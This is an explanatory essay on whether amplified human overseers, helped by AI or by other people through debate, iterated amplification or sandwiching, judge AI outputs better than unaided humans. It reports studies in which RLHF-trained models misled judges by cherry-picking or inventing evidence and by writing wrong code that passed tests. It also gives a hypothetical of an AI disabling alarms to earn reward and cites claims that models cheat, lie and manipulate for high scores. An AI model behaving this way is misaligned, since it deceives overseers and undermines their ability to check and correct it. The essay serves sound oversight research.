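# Whether amplified human overseers judge better than unaided humans, and in what circumstances

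## What an amplified overseer is, and what it means to judge better

An amplified overseer is a person who judges the work of an AI system with help that extends their judgment. The help may come from other AI systems, many people who each take a part of the question, or a fixed procedure such as a debate between two AIs. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, also study this idea under the name "scalable oversight". The idea assumes that a person judges better with such help than alone, which experiments can partly test.

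### Why developers train on human verdicts

When a computer can check an answer, as with a sum, developers can train a model on the result of that check. Most of what they want from a chatbot, such as a helpful and honest reply, can't be checked this way, so they rely on people. People could write good replies for the model to imitate. However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, points out that rating a reply is easier, faster and cheaper than writing one, and that comparing two replies provides information that a single example lacks. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The developers then adjust the first model until its outputs score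 well with the reward model.

The reward model is thus a proxy for the human verdict, which is a proxy for the truth. Training optimizes for the reward, so if a wrong answer looks right to the judge, it earns as much as a right one, and the AI can gain by getting better at making its answers look right. An AI that wins approval by exploiting the judge's errors is judge hacking.

A judge may be unable to evaluate work that is too long, too technical or too subtle. Shah and colleagues note that even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify a legal contract of several thousand pages, and that a human overseer may have no way to assess a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Tired or careless raters may also fall back on rules of thumb such as "longer is better", which the reward model then learns.

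In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the outputs of two small language models before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long passages and the other wrote programs. Judges had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and they could write and run tests on the programs. After RLHF, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points on programs and by 6.0 or 9.4 points on questions, depending on the reward model, but correctness barely rose. With one of the two reward models, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, judges approved 41.0% of the answers before and 65.1% after. The trained question-answering model cherry-picked evidence from the passage or made it up. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and more often passed the judges' tests while still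 being wrong.

Two features of the set-up probably made the effect larger. The judges were in a hurry, and programs were rewarded for passing just the two easiest tests, because judges in a pilot study had written roughly that many. The models had seven billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems have, so the numbers do not carry over, though the mechanism might.

### Ways of helping the judge

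The simplest way to help a judge is to give them more time. The long passages in that experiment come from QuALITY, a reading test whose stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and a judge who reads the whole story needs little other assistance. Developers can seldom afford to give judges this much time at scale. Wen and colleagues describe verdicts from untimed experts as too expensive for large-scale training.

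More people help if the question can be divided. *Iterated Amplification and Debate* (Askell, 2019), a set of slides, uses the security of a large computer network as an example. Nobody can judge every detail of the network, but one person can consider attacks on the servers, another attacks on the routers, and a third how the two might interact. These tasks can be divided further until someone only has to decide whether one line in a log file is suspicious. The third person's task is the difficult one, because some dangers arise only from a combination of parts and can't be seen by anyone who looks at a single part.

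AI helpers can explain technical terms, fetch and summarize papers, or point to the few lines of a contract that contain a flaw. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines amplification as a human answering a question with access to a model. Iterated amplification, the original proposal, trains a new model on such answers and repeats the process. Help can also follow the rules of a structured procedure, such as debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and the judge picks the winner, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

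All help from an AI carries the risk of over-reliance, which means accepting the AI's advice when that advice is wrong. Shah and colleagues warn that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI and so add nothing.

Google DeepMind defines "amplified oversight" by its goal and leaves the method open. The goal, according to Shah and colleagues, is for a human's feedback on a single output of a superhuman AI to be as good as if that human understood all of the AI's reasons for producing it and had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision. Their main idea is to use the AI itself to reveal its reasons, with debate as the leading example. They keep people in the process so that human values decide the outcome, though they say how people should be involved is an open question. They also concede that some reasons may be impossible to put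 into words, for instance when an AI acts on a statistical pattern in a large body of data. No experiment can show that an overseer has fully met the goal, because there is no human with unlimited ability to reflect to compare against.

### Better at what, and when

Proponents of amplification mean three different things when they claim that it improves judgment. The overseer may consider more consequences, for example because helpers investigate side effects that one person would never get to. The overseer may be more accurate on questions that have a right answer. The overseer may also come to understand their own values and reasons better.

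Evidence that an overseer judges better in one of these senses is only weak evidence that they do in the others. Almost any experiment with an answer key measures accuracy. Consequences are harder to score, since many arrive late or are never traced to the decision. Values have no answer key. A lawyer can tell a client what a clause does, for example, but only the client can say whether he wanted that. Askell suggests that a question as large as how to distribute all public health resources might rest on judgments that anyone can make, such as that saving 20 minutes of a person's life is better than saving 10, all else being equal. We can't learn from an accuracy score whether enough such judgments add up to a policy that the person would endorse.

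The claim that the gains survive in unusual situations also combines several claims, because a situation can be unusual in different ways. It may be rare, as when a reviewer who has passed hundreds of harmless requests in a row meets a dangerous one of a familiar type and must still be paying attention. It may be of an unfamiliar kind, which requires new understanding as well as attention. Or someone may have chosen it to mislead. Average accuracy is the wrong measure in that case, because a judge who errs on one case in a hundred does well on a random sample but badly against an opponent who can search for that one case. The search can also happen without a human opponent, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where RLHF had this effect without anyone intending it.

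A trained AI system can also fail in an unusual situation because its training never covered a case of that kind, even if every verdict it was trained on was right. Better judges alone do not fix this problem. Shah and colleagues treat it separately, under what they call robust training, which widens the range of cases the system learns from.

### What to compare the overseer with

A reported gain means little until one knows what the experimenters compared it with, and the comparisons differ a good deal in difficulty.

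The *unaided human* judges with no AI help and with ordinary time and materials. Many experiments weaken this baseline by imposing a short time limit or hiding the text that the question is about. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which used language models in place of human judges, therefore tested the judge alone both without and with the article. Beating a judge who cannot see the article shows that the helpers passed on some information. Matching a judge who has read it would be far more impressive, and Kenton and colleagues count that as part of strong evidence for debate.

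The *AI alone* answers with no person involved. This comparison is cheap to run, and it is often the hardest to beat.

Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) introduced. A single consultant, human or AI, argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions, and the experimenters assign the wrong answer half the time. In that paper, human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge in 40% of cases. The set-up imitates a bad case of RLHF, in which human feedback cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues admit that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because assigning the wrong answer half the time lowers the judge's accuracy.

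That objection led Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, to propose a stronger comparison, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend. In his version, the AI is trained to be convincing and its choice is the final answer, whereas Kenton and colleagues let the judge decide. Roger argues that an AI rewarded for convincing the judge will pick the answer with the more persuasive best case. It will therefore pick the correct answer whenever that answer has the stronger case, even if it would otherwise prefer to deceive. If the two cases are equally persuasive, a hostile AI can choose the wrong answer without losing reward, while a consultant with a randomly assigned side would at least leave the judge right half the time. Roger replies that in such a case one should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI.

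The argument depends on c > i, and a researcher who replied to Roger's post saw no reason to assume it. A layman who hears only one side might accept a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational as readily as a proof that it is irrational. Another reply, from someone who had worked on the consultancy experiments, defended the even odds. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the judge can score 90% by agreeing with everything, "while not supervising it at all", and the experiment can no longer measure how much the judge learned from the exchange. So consultancy is suited to measuring how much information an oversight method conveys, and open consultancy to choosing which method to use.

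Open consultancy is also closer to how people ordinarily use models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a situation structured like a consultancy, and nobody instructs a commercial model to be wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) therefore studies judges under open consultancy, with and without measures to help them.

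*Expert truth* is the upper benchmark, the verdict of people with the skill and time the judge lacks, and it is often a fixed label. For the QuALITY questions that Wen and colleagues used, three to five readers with no time limit determined the correct answer, while an average of 34 tests determined whether a program was correct.

### Sandwiching

Amplified oversight matters most where no human can check the AI, but in those cases nobody can check the overseer either. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed a way around this problem called "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then look for a process by which the weaker group can reproduce the stronger group's judgments. For instance, people who cannot code could try to get a coding model to perform as well as it does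 with feedback from software engineers, or people fluent in only one of two languages could try to do the same with a translation model. Cotra had in mind the kinds of help described above, along with better training for the human workers.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a research design. Non-experts work with the model, using any method of oversight, until they are convinced that it performs well. They get no input from experts during this stage, not even written materials. Experts then compare the result with what their own careful supervision would have achieved, and the researchers revise the method and repeat the process. The goal is a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, without experts to catch their mistakes.

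Few studies run the full sandwiching design. Bowman and colleagues relaxed it in their own experiment by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by replacing the experts with fixed labels. Labels make it possible to count errors, but not to measure how well an expert would have done with the same model. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people who direct an AI to build software from plain-language requirements, and uses the gap between non-expert and expert supervision as its measure.

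Sandwiching can measure judgment only up to the level of the experts. It also does not specifically test judgment in unusual situations. Bowman and colleagues drew their questions at random from existing tests, so their results measure how people judge on average.

### The share of the gap closed

A simple fraction puts results from different tasks on one scale:

share of the gap closed = (amplified − unaided) / (expert − unaided)

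Each term in the fraction is an accuracy on the same questions. Zero means the help left accuracy unchanged, one means the overseer judged as well as the expert, and a negative value means the help lowered accuracy. Researchers who train strong models on weaker models' labels use a measure of the same form, the "performance gap recovered", which *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) credits to Burns and colleagues. The fraction becomes unreliable when experts are hardly better than unaided people, because dividing by such a small gap makes a chance difference look like a large effect.

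The fraction of the gap closed leaves out how well the AI does alone. Suppose that unaided people judge 60% of answers correctly, amplified people 75% and experts 90%. The help has closed (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or half, of the gap. But if the AI alone is right 80% of the time, using its answers directly would be more accurate than relying on the amplified people. A study can therefore show that amplified overseers judge better than unaided ones without showing that they are worth using. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) makes a similar distinction for strong models trained by weaker ones. Besides the gap recovered, it reports a second ratio that shows when training the strong model directly on a few correct labels would be better.

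The 75% overseer might still be worth having, depending on which errors matter. Say the AI in the invented case gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. The overseer rejects 10 of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 15 of the right ones, which makes 75 correct verdicts. Deferring to the AI would give 80 correct verdicts but let all 20 wrong answers through. If accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, the overseer is the better choice despite the lower score.

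## The original proposal: a human overseer helped by copies of the system being trained

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later helped invent RLHF, asked in 2014 whether a powerful AI needs a goal. A goal-directed machine takes whatever action best brings about some outcome, so its designers must specify that outcome correctly. Christiano suggested building an "approval-directed agent" instead, which takes the action its overseer would most approve of. He explained the idea using a human overseer called Hugh and an AI called Arthur.

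### Arthur, Hugh and the bridge

For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give if he considered the action at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to rate anything himself, because Arthur relies on predicted ratings.

Hugh rates actions rather than whole futures, which makes his job manageable but limits what Arthur can do. In a game of chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think good after long study, which may not be the best moves. Arthur takes only actions that look good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decision.

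Christiano accepted this limit because he expected approval-directed agents to fail gently. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work and somebody notices. A machine with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the error. An approval-directed agent can also act in situations nobody foresaw, because it does whatever Hugh would most approve of. This helps only if Hugh judges well in the new situation and Arthur still predicts him correctly.

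Arthur's choices depend heavily on how Hugh assigns ratings. Suppose Arthur must either drive across a bridge or take a detour. He thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, and the detour has an expected rating of 0.01. Arthur therefore drives across, taking a 1% risk of disaster to save a few minutes.

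Hugh can avoid this by rating actions according to what Arthur knew, so that crossing an unchecked bridge earns a low rating even when the bridge is sound. He can also make the ratings reflect the stakes. If a safe crossing earns 1, a collapse earns 0 and the detour earns 0.995, the detour earns more than the 0.99 Arthur can expect from crossing. Christiano thought Hugh should probably do both, and that this would be easier if Hugh understood what Arthur was thinking and why. So even in this small example, the overseer needs to know a lot about the agent's reasoning.

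### Where a smarter overseer could come from

If Arthur becomes much more capable than Hugh, most of that ability is wasted. A thorough enough search through possible actions will also find some that Hugh would rate highly by mistake, including actions whose mere description would manipulate him. Hugh therefore needs to be smarter than whatever process proposes the actions.

Christiano proposed bootstrapping, in which a person who thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than they are, and that agent can then help the person oversee a slightly smarter one. Hugh, the human overseer, consults Arthur, the system being trained, while rating Arthur's proposals. Training occasionally calls for a real rating from Hugh, and Arthur learns to predict those ratings. Arthur is little help at first, but as it improves, the two together become a better overseer, so Arthur's later training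 is based on better judgments.

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealized end point of this process. In HCH, a person named Hugh has an hour to answer a question and can pass subquestions to copies of himself. Each copy also has an hour and can pass subquestions to further copies, without end. Nobody could build this, but the trained system is supposed to approximate it.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training method called iterated amplification. In its notation, Amplify^H(X) is a team made up of a human, H, and several copies of the AI being trained, X. To answer a question, H thinks of useful subquestions, copies of X answer them, and H uses the subanswers to decide on a final answer. X is then trained to give the team's answer directly, a stage called distillation, which is necessary because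 the team is slow. Copies of the new X join H in a new team, and the cycle repeats.

One of their examples of a task too large for any human to judge is designing a transit system. Suppose, to invent a case, that a city wants to know whether to replace its busiest bus line with a tram. The plans run to hundreds of pages, more than Hugh can absorb in an hour, so he asks copies of the system how many people would ride the tram, what it would cost over thirty years, and who would be worse off. The copy given the last question asks other copies which stops would close and how many people over 75 live far from the remaining stops. A copy with a map and a census table counts, say, 340 such people, most of them near one hospital. The copies pass that number back to Hugh, who must then decide whether faster journeys for thousands of passengers justify the harm to these residents, or ask whether a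 minibus could serve the hospital.

During training, the tree grows from the bottom. At first X answers at random, so Hugh gets no help and can handle only the simplest questions, such as counting people on a map. X learns to answer those. With that help, Hugh can work out who would be worse off, and X then learns to answer that question in one step. A round later, Hugh and X can answer the question about the tram. Hugh never divides a question more than once, but if all goes well, the final model approximates a team of copies of Hugh whose size grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

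Distillation usually loses some of the slow team's ability, because the fast model reproduces the team imperfectly. A round of amplification and distillation makes progress only when amplification adds more ability than distillation loses.

The same pattern of slow search followed by fast imitation produced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. But the rules of Go determine who won, so a program with bad habits will eventually lose games. Christiano and colleagues stress that iterated amplification has no such external measure. What counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the human divides questions and combines the answers. The method can therefore be used where nobody can write down a score, but if Hugh consistently combines answers badly, X will learn to do the same.

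### Why the helpers should improve judgment

The argument that Hugh considers more consequences is the simplest. One person with an hour can follow up a few effects of the tram, while a tree can assign each effect to someone who has an hour to spend on it. The weak point is the list of subquestions, because extra copies won't help if nobody thinks to ask about the hospital, and copies of one person are likely to overlook the same things.

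The argument for the scheme's accuracy is that small questions are easier than large ones. Hugh might misjudge a tram scheme but will seldom miscount houses on a map. He can also ask the same question in two different ways and investigate when the answers disagree. This protects him against random slips, but much less against errors that all the copies share. Christiano has also described a narrower aim. In comments on a later summary of the scheme, he said it was meant to produce an AI that never intentionally does something catastrophic, not really to prevent catastrophic mistakes.

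The phrase "if he considered it at length" makes Hugh's self-knowledge relevant. His first reaction to the tram may depend on whether he takes the bus. With helpers he can ask how the change would look to a passenger who cannot walk far, whether he would accept the same trade-off in another district, and which of his reasons he would still hold afterwards. Christiano himself worried about this part of the case, because long reflection may change a person's priorities instead of revealing them. Someone who thinks for a simulated thousand years might stop caring about the real world. Christiano considered "What I would say after a few hours" a safer standard, because it stays close to ordinary life, and he hoped that many small extensions of the overseer would be more predictable than one large one. But he had no test for whether a given change improved the overseer's self-knowledge.

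### What the 2018 experiment showed

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model was given a permutation, or reordering, of the numbers 1 to 64 and had to work out where a number ends up after the permutation is applied k times. In another, it had to find the shortest distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. The other three were evaluating a chain of variable assignments, adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, and finding the root of a tree.

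These puzzles can be split into smaller ones of the same kind. For example, to find where a number ends up after 64 applications, one can ask where it is after 32 and then where that result is after another 32. A model that has learned 32 applications can therefore help produce training answers for 64, even if nobody gives it a correct one.

The experimenters wrote an algorithm to play the part of H, so no human divided the questions. They also trained a second model, H′, to imitate the algorithm so that they could consult the algorithm less often. Four processes ran in parallel: the algorithm and X answered questions together, H′ learned from the algorithm's choices, H′ and X answered many more questions together, and X learned from those answers.

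The experiments compared iterated amplification with training a model on the true answers to the same puzzles. Iterated amplification solved all five puzzles with "at worst a modest slowdown" and about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples from the expert to learn how to divide the questions, while training on the true answers took tens of millions of examples.

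The result was not obvious beforehand, because X was learning from a team that included X, and its early errors could have compounded. The experiment shows that they need not. But it compares two ways of training a model and contains no human judges, aided or unaided. The algorithm in H's place always divided the question correctly, which a person may fail to do. The paper says that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". It also notes that the training questions must cover every subquestion that will come up. The designers of the puzzles could arrange that, but nobody knows in advance every subquestion that a question like the tram one will raise.

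### Can many short efforts replace one long one?

The scheme relies on a property its supporters call universality. Roughly, a team of limited reasoners is universal if it can reach any conclusion that a cleverer or longer-lived thinker could. If the team is not universal, a capable AI may know things that its amplified overseer cannot find out, and the overseer then loses the advantage that was supposed to keep the AI in check.

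The tree can supply plenty of labour. If each person asks ten subquestions and the tree goes six levels below the top, it contains 1,111,111 people, and an hour from each adds up to more than 550 working years. There is also a simple argument that these separate hours can achieve as much as continuous work. Hugh works for an hour and writes notes, the next copy reads them and works for another hour, and so on. If the notes record everything that matters, the chain can get as far as one Hugh would have got in several years.

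That "if" matters a lot, because much of what people learn over years is hard to put into notes. A beginner who inherits a grandmaster's notebook will not play like a grandmaster, and a radiologist learns to spot a shadow on a scan by reading thousands of them. Christiano and his co-authors point out that the distilled model can learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole, even though its training answers came from dividing the problem up. These shortcuts make the model faster, and perhaps better at filling gaps, but its training still rewards it for matching the team's answers, so they don't give it insight that the team lacks.

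In another sense, universality is too easy to achieve. A large enough group of clerks following written rules can carry out any computation, including one that designs a weapon or plans a deception. Each clerk would copy symbols correctly and mean no harm, but none would know what the group was computing. So besides being able to reach every conclusion, the tree needs people who understand enough of what they pass along for their good intentions to have some effect on the result.

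In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that aligning advanced AI is extremely difficult, doubted that many short-lived reasoners could replace one who comes to understand the whole problem. He also doubted that combining aligned parts guarantees an aligned system. He questioned the distillation step as well, because a trained imitation of a person is a different kind of thing from the person, and may behave like the person on every training case but differently on a case that matters.

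Christiano's answer relies on corrigibility, his term for an AI leaving people able to correct it and helping them do so. The model then does not have to copy Hugh exactly. If it is slightly flawed but corrigible, it will help find its own flaws, and each amplified overseer will be a little ahead of the model it trains. This addresses the worry about inexact imitation, because the scheme only requires errors to be small enough to notice and repair. It helps less with the other worries. The overseer still has to stay ahead of the model in the relevant respect, which is the universality question again, and a model that only appears corrigible would not reveal its flaws.

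Yudkowsky remained unconvinced in August 2026, when he debated Geoffrey Irving, one of the originators of AI safety via debate. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky's view that aligning superhuman AI is beyond the reach of current human institutions "or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

### Actions known to work only from experience

A further difficulty came up when Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the scheme, asked Christiano why an overseer who cannot understand an action should not simply rate it low. Low ratings would hold the agent back for a while, but later rounds of amplification could make up the loss.

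Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. An overseer who approves only what they understand would have had to reject aspirin. Amplification might eventually find the explanation, but by then a more capable agent would have found other actions that work for even more obscure reasons. An AI limited to actions its overseer understands would always lag behind one without that limit, and developers would be tempted to use the unrestricted one.

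Dai then asked why the overseer couldn't approve an action because the record showed it had worked. Christiano objected that the agent may know why an apparent success isn't a real one. Suppose Hugh has an AI protect his computers and rewards it whenever there seem to have been no attacks. The AI can earn the reward by disabling the alarms, and the record will show no attacks. The AI can exploit Hugh's judgment because he trusts results, whereas the limit in the chess example came from trusting only reasons.

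Christiano added that rating actions in advance does not remove the risk. An overseer may expect an action to work only because similar actions have worked before, and can be fooled in the same way. An overseer who refuses to reason like this gives up performance. Dai replied that a human deciding alone seems to run the same risk. For example, someone testing security measures may happen on one that confuses the attack detector, see fewer alarms, and use that measure more.

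Christiano's proposed solution is *informed oversight*, in which the overseer knows everything the agent knows about the action. Dai suggested letting the overseer see the agent's training data. Christiano thought this was a reason to believe informed oversight is achievable, but not a way to guarantee it, because the overseer might not learn as much from the data as the agent did. Asking the agent for an explanation may also fall short, since the agent may have learned a complicated regularity that no explanation conveys. After this exchange, the scheme still requires informed oversight without providing a way to achieve it.

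This matters most in unusual situations. Past results are a reasonable guide when a new case resembles earlier ones, but in an unfamiliar case an overseer has to rely on reasons, which may not be available to anyone.

### The proposal in 2026

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, argues in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) that researchers should separate Christiano's idea of approval from the method for achieving it. He rejects iterated amplification because he thinks its algorithms would not work very well and would produce systems too weak to matter much, either as a danger or as a protection. One reader replied that a recent model's apparent solution of an open mathematics problem is a reason to be less confident of this. This evidence is only indirect, because it concerns what a model can do in a field where proofs are comparatively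 easy to check, not what a model can learn from a human-led tree of copies.

Byrnes wants to keep the way approval direction deals with manipulation, which he explains with an argument from Abram Demski (2018). An AI that maximizes a human's future approval has a reason to deceive or brainwash the human. An approval-directed agent instead judges each plan by how the human would rate it now, and the human would give a low rating to a plan to brainwash him. Byrnes sees something similar in human pride. A man who admires an honest friend may want the friend's praise but not want to win it by a trick, because when he considers the trick, he imagines what the friend would think of it.

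Byrnes names two problems and credits both to Demski. The first is that no human can rate all the plans an AI considers. Byrnes estimates that a person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, and useful work from AI systems would take billions or trillions of ratings. A learned model of the human must give nearly all of them, and at some point its ratings may diverge from the person's. The second is that the human may not understand the plan. If an AI inventing new nanotechnology proposes an experiment in terms no scientist has heard of, even an accurate model of today's supervisor couldn't rate it usefully.

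Iterated amplification was supposed to solve both problems. Regular new ratings from the real Hugh would keep the stand-in accurate, and a tree of helpers would make the plan intelligible to him. Byrnes doubts the tree would work, so he needs another solution, and he says he does not have one. The example of pride shows at most that a mind can care about approval without trying to get it by cheating. Another reader asked what would correct an imagined judge whose approval had drifted away from what is actually good. Someone who admires a living friend can be told that he has misread that friend, and a stand-in inside a machine would need some equivalent correction.

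Christiano now speaks mostly about how current training methods go wrong. He gave three public lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026, which AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) lists under alignment, oversight and coordination. At the start of the first lecture, he describes "an escalating conflict with the AI systems we build" and calls the available fixes "promising but partial" (transcript by Christiano and Wiblin). The introduction by 80,000 Hours, the careers organization that republished the lectures, summarizes his view that current methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. Neither that summary nor his opening outline of the three lectures mentions iterated amplification.

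In a press session the month before, he was similarly doubtful about human feedback, saying that RLHF is "extremely difficult to scale" and "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. He also predicted that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to review other AI. In 2014 he had proposed AI assistance for the overseer as a way to make strong systems safe. By 2026 he expected people to depend on it whether or not it was safe. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) adds that AI systems can obscure what they are doing, which complicates this reliance.

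According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview published days after the lectures, Christiano still expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) to help, but only for the next few generations of models. He gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. His own research at the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit he founded, is now on white-box analysis, which studies what happens inside a neural network. If it succeeded, an overseer might be able to learn some of what a model knows without relying on the model to explain it. BetaKit reports that he puts the centre's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

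## Early tests with people in place of machines

The puzzle experiments of 2018 put an algorithm in the human's place, so they could not show whether people judge better with help. AI systems of that time also could not have helped much with questions in ordinary language. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed experiments in which people would play the AI helpers, another person would judge, and the experimenters would see whether the procedure led the judge to the right answer. This resembles the "Wizard of Oz" technique used in research on how people use computers, in which a hidden person plays the machine, but Irving and Askell did not propose hiding anyone.

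Good questions for such an experiment are hard to find. The experimenters have to know the right answer, the judge must not know it, and a wrong answer has to be plausible enough to defend. The helpers need to know more than the judge, but the judge still needs something to check. For example, two people who have seen a coin land can't usefully debate the result in front of someone who hasn't. A human liar may also hesitate and give himself away, so the honest debater may win for a reason that would not apply to an AI. Irving and Askell also warned that honest debaters might win only because their opponents had not practised lying.

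### Small pieces of a large problem

HCH, Christiano's imagined tree of human copies, works only if people can solve a large problem in small pieces, with each person knowing little about the whole. Ought, a research non-profit, studied this under the name *factored cognition*. From September to November 2018, it had programmers work in relay on problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that require both some insight and a working program. An easy one is to count the ways of writing 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with the problem and the notes and code so far, then handed over to someone who had seen none of it.

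Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. The volunteers averaged 72 minutes per problem started, while one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. But they spread their time unevenly, and only 25 of the problems had more than five players. Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison with people working alone and concluded only that relay is "probably less efficient" when the players are inexperienced. Goldhaber later wrote that the trial had not settled much about factored cognition.

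The players' difficulties are more informative than the score. One player recalled spending a whole ten-minute turn reading a ten-page document. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest relay, with 41 players, failed, probably because of a bug in a single line of code that remained at the end. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, which was too much for ten minutes.

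In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) turned from solving problems to judging arguments. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim, even if it was false, with subclaims and short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that counted against it. Each judge saw one step of this argument, without the review, and estimated how likely that step's claim was to be true. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

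The analysis covers 2,722 judgments of 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the main claim could not tell true from false. Accuracy was 65% when judges also saw quotes and 69% when they saw both subclaims and quotes. Always answering "false" would have scored about 51%.

Those percentages overstate the procedure's accuracy, because Ought chose two settings after seeing the data: which of the judges' differing estimates to use for each step, and how high that estimate had to be for the step to pass. With the median estimate and a pass mark of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%. Even at the favourable settings, the procedure rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, though it accepted only one of the 25 false ones. If that result held up with settings fixed in advance, the procedure might suit an overseer who fears wrong approvals far more than wrong rejections.

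Ought also examined nine false claims that judges accepted under another setting. In eight of them, the judges had not noticed that necessary evidence was missing. The second expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotes and no quote could show that something was absent. In another kind of case, the evidence was present but scattered. One false claim was that a film features "a group of high-school activists", and in the supporting quotes the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". Several remarks across the review made clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but no single 200-character quote could correct the impression.

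Ought suggested letting the second expert object in their own words and using larger trees, but had tried neither. It also listed reasons to doubt that the results would generalize: its own staff, who knew the aim, wrote the claims and picked ones that suited this kind of argument, and adding subclaims to the quotes made no clear difference. A judge with a few quotes did better than a judge with nothing, but that baseline was easy to beat. Ought did not test whether a group of such judges could match one person who had read the review.

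### How a debate can settle a long argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AIs take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, up to a fixed limit. A human judge then decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and developers would train both by having the system play against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did.

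The judge can decide a debate without hearing every argument. Irving and Askell imagine an assistant that recommends holidays, with one debater proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and the Alaska debater has no answer. The judge has heard nothing about heat, jet lag or cost. But a skilled debater picks the objection most likely to win, so if that one fails, the others would probably have failed too.

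Debate spares the judge much more work when the argument is long. Suppose an argument has about a million steps and one of them is wrong. The critic points to the half that contains the error, then to the quarter, and so on. After 20 choices only one step is left, since 2^20 is 1,048,576, and the judge checks only that step. This works only if the other debater commits to intermediate results and the critic knows where the error is.

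The main theorem in *AI safety via debate* describes how much a debate can help a judge, in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge who examines a single answer directly can settle questions in the class NP, where a yes has a short proof that is quick to check. If the same judge watches a debate, they can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer using memory that grows only moderately with the size of the question, however long the computation takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

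The theorem assumes that the judge is an algorithm that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time and gets the last small step right. Human judges can get that step wrong because they tire, misread the question or prefer the more charming debater. The theorem also assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which human debaters can't do on hard questions because it would require unlimited computing power.

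Irving and Askell suspected that debate might improve some judges' decisions and worsen others'. A judge who drops a prejudice once someone points it out would do better with debaters than alone, but a judge who enjoys hearing the prejudice confirmed would teach debaters to confirm it by rewarding them when they did. There might then be a threshold of ability above which debate works and below which it does harm, but Irving and Askell called this only an intuition.

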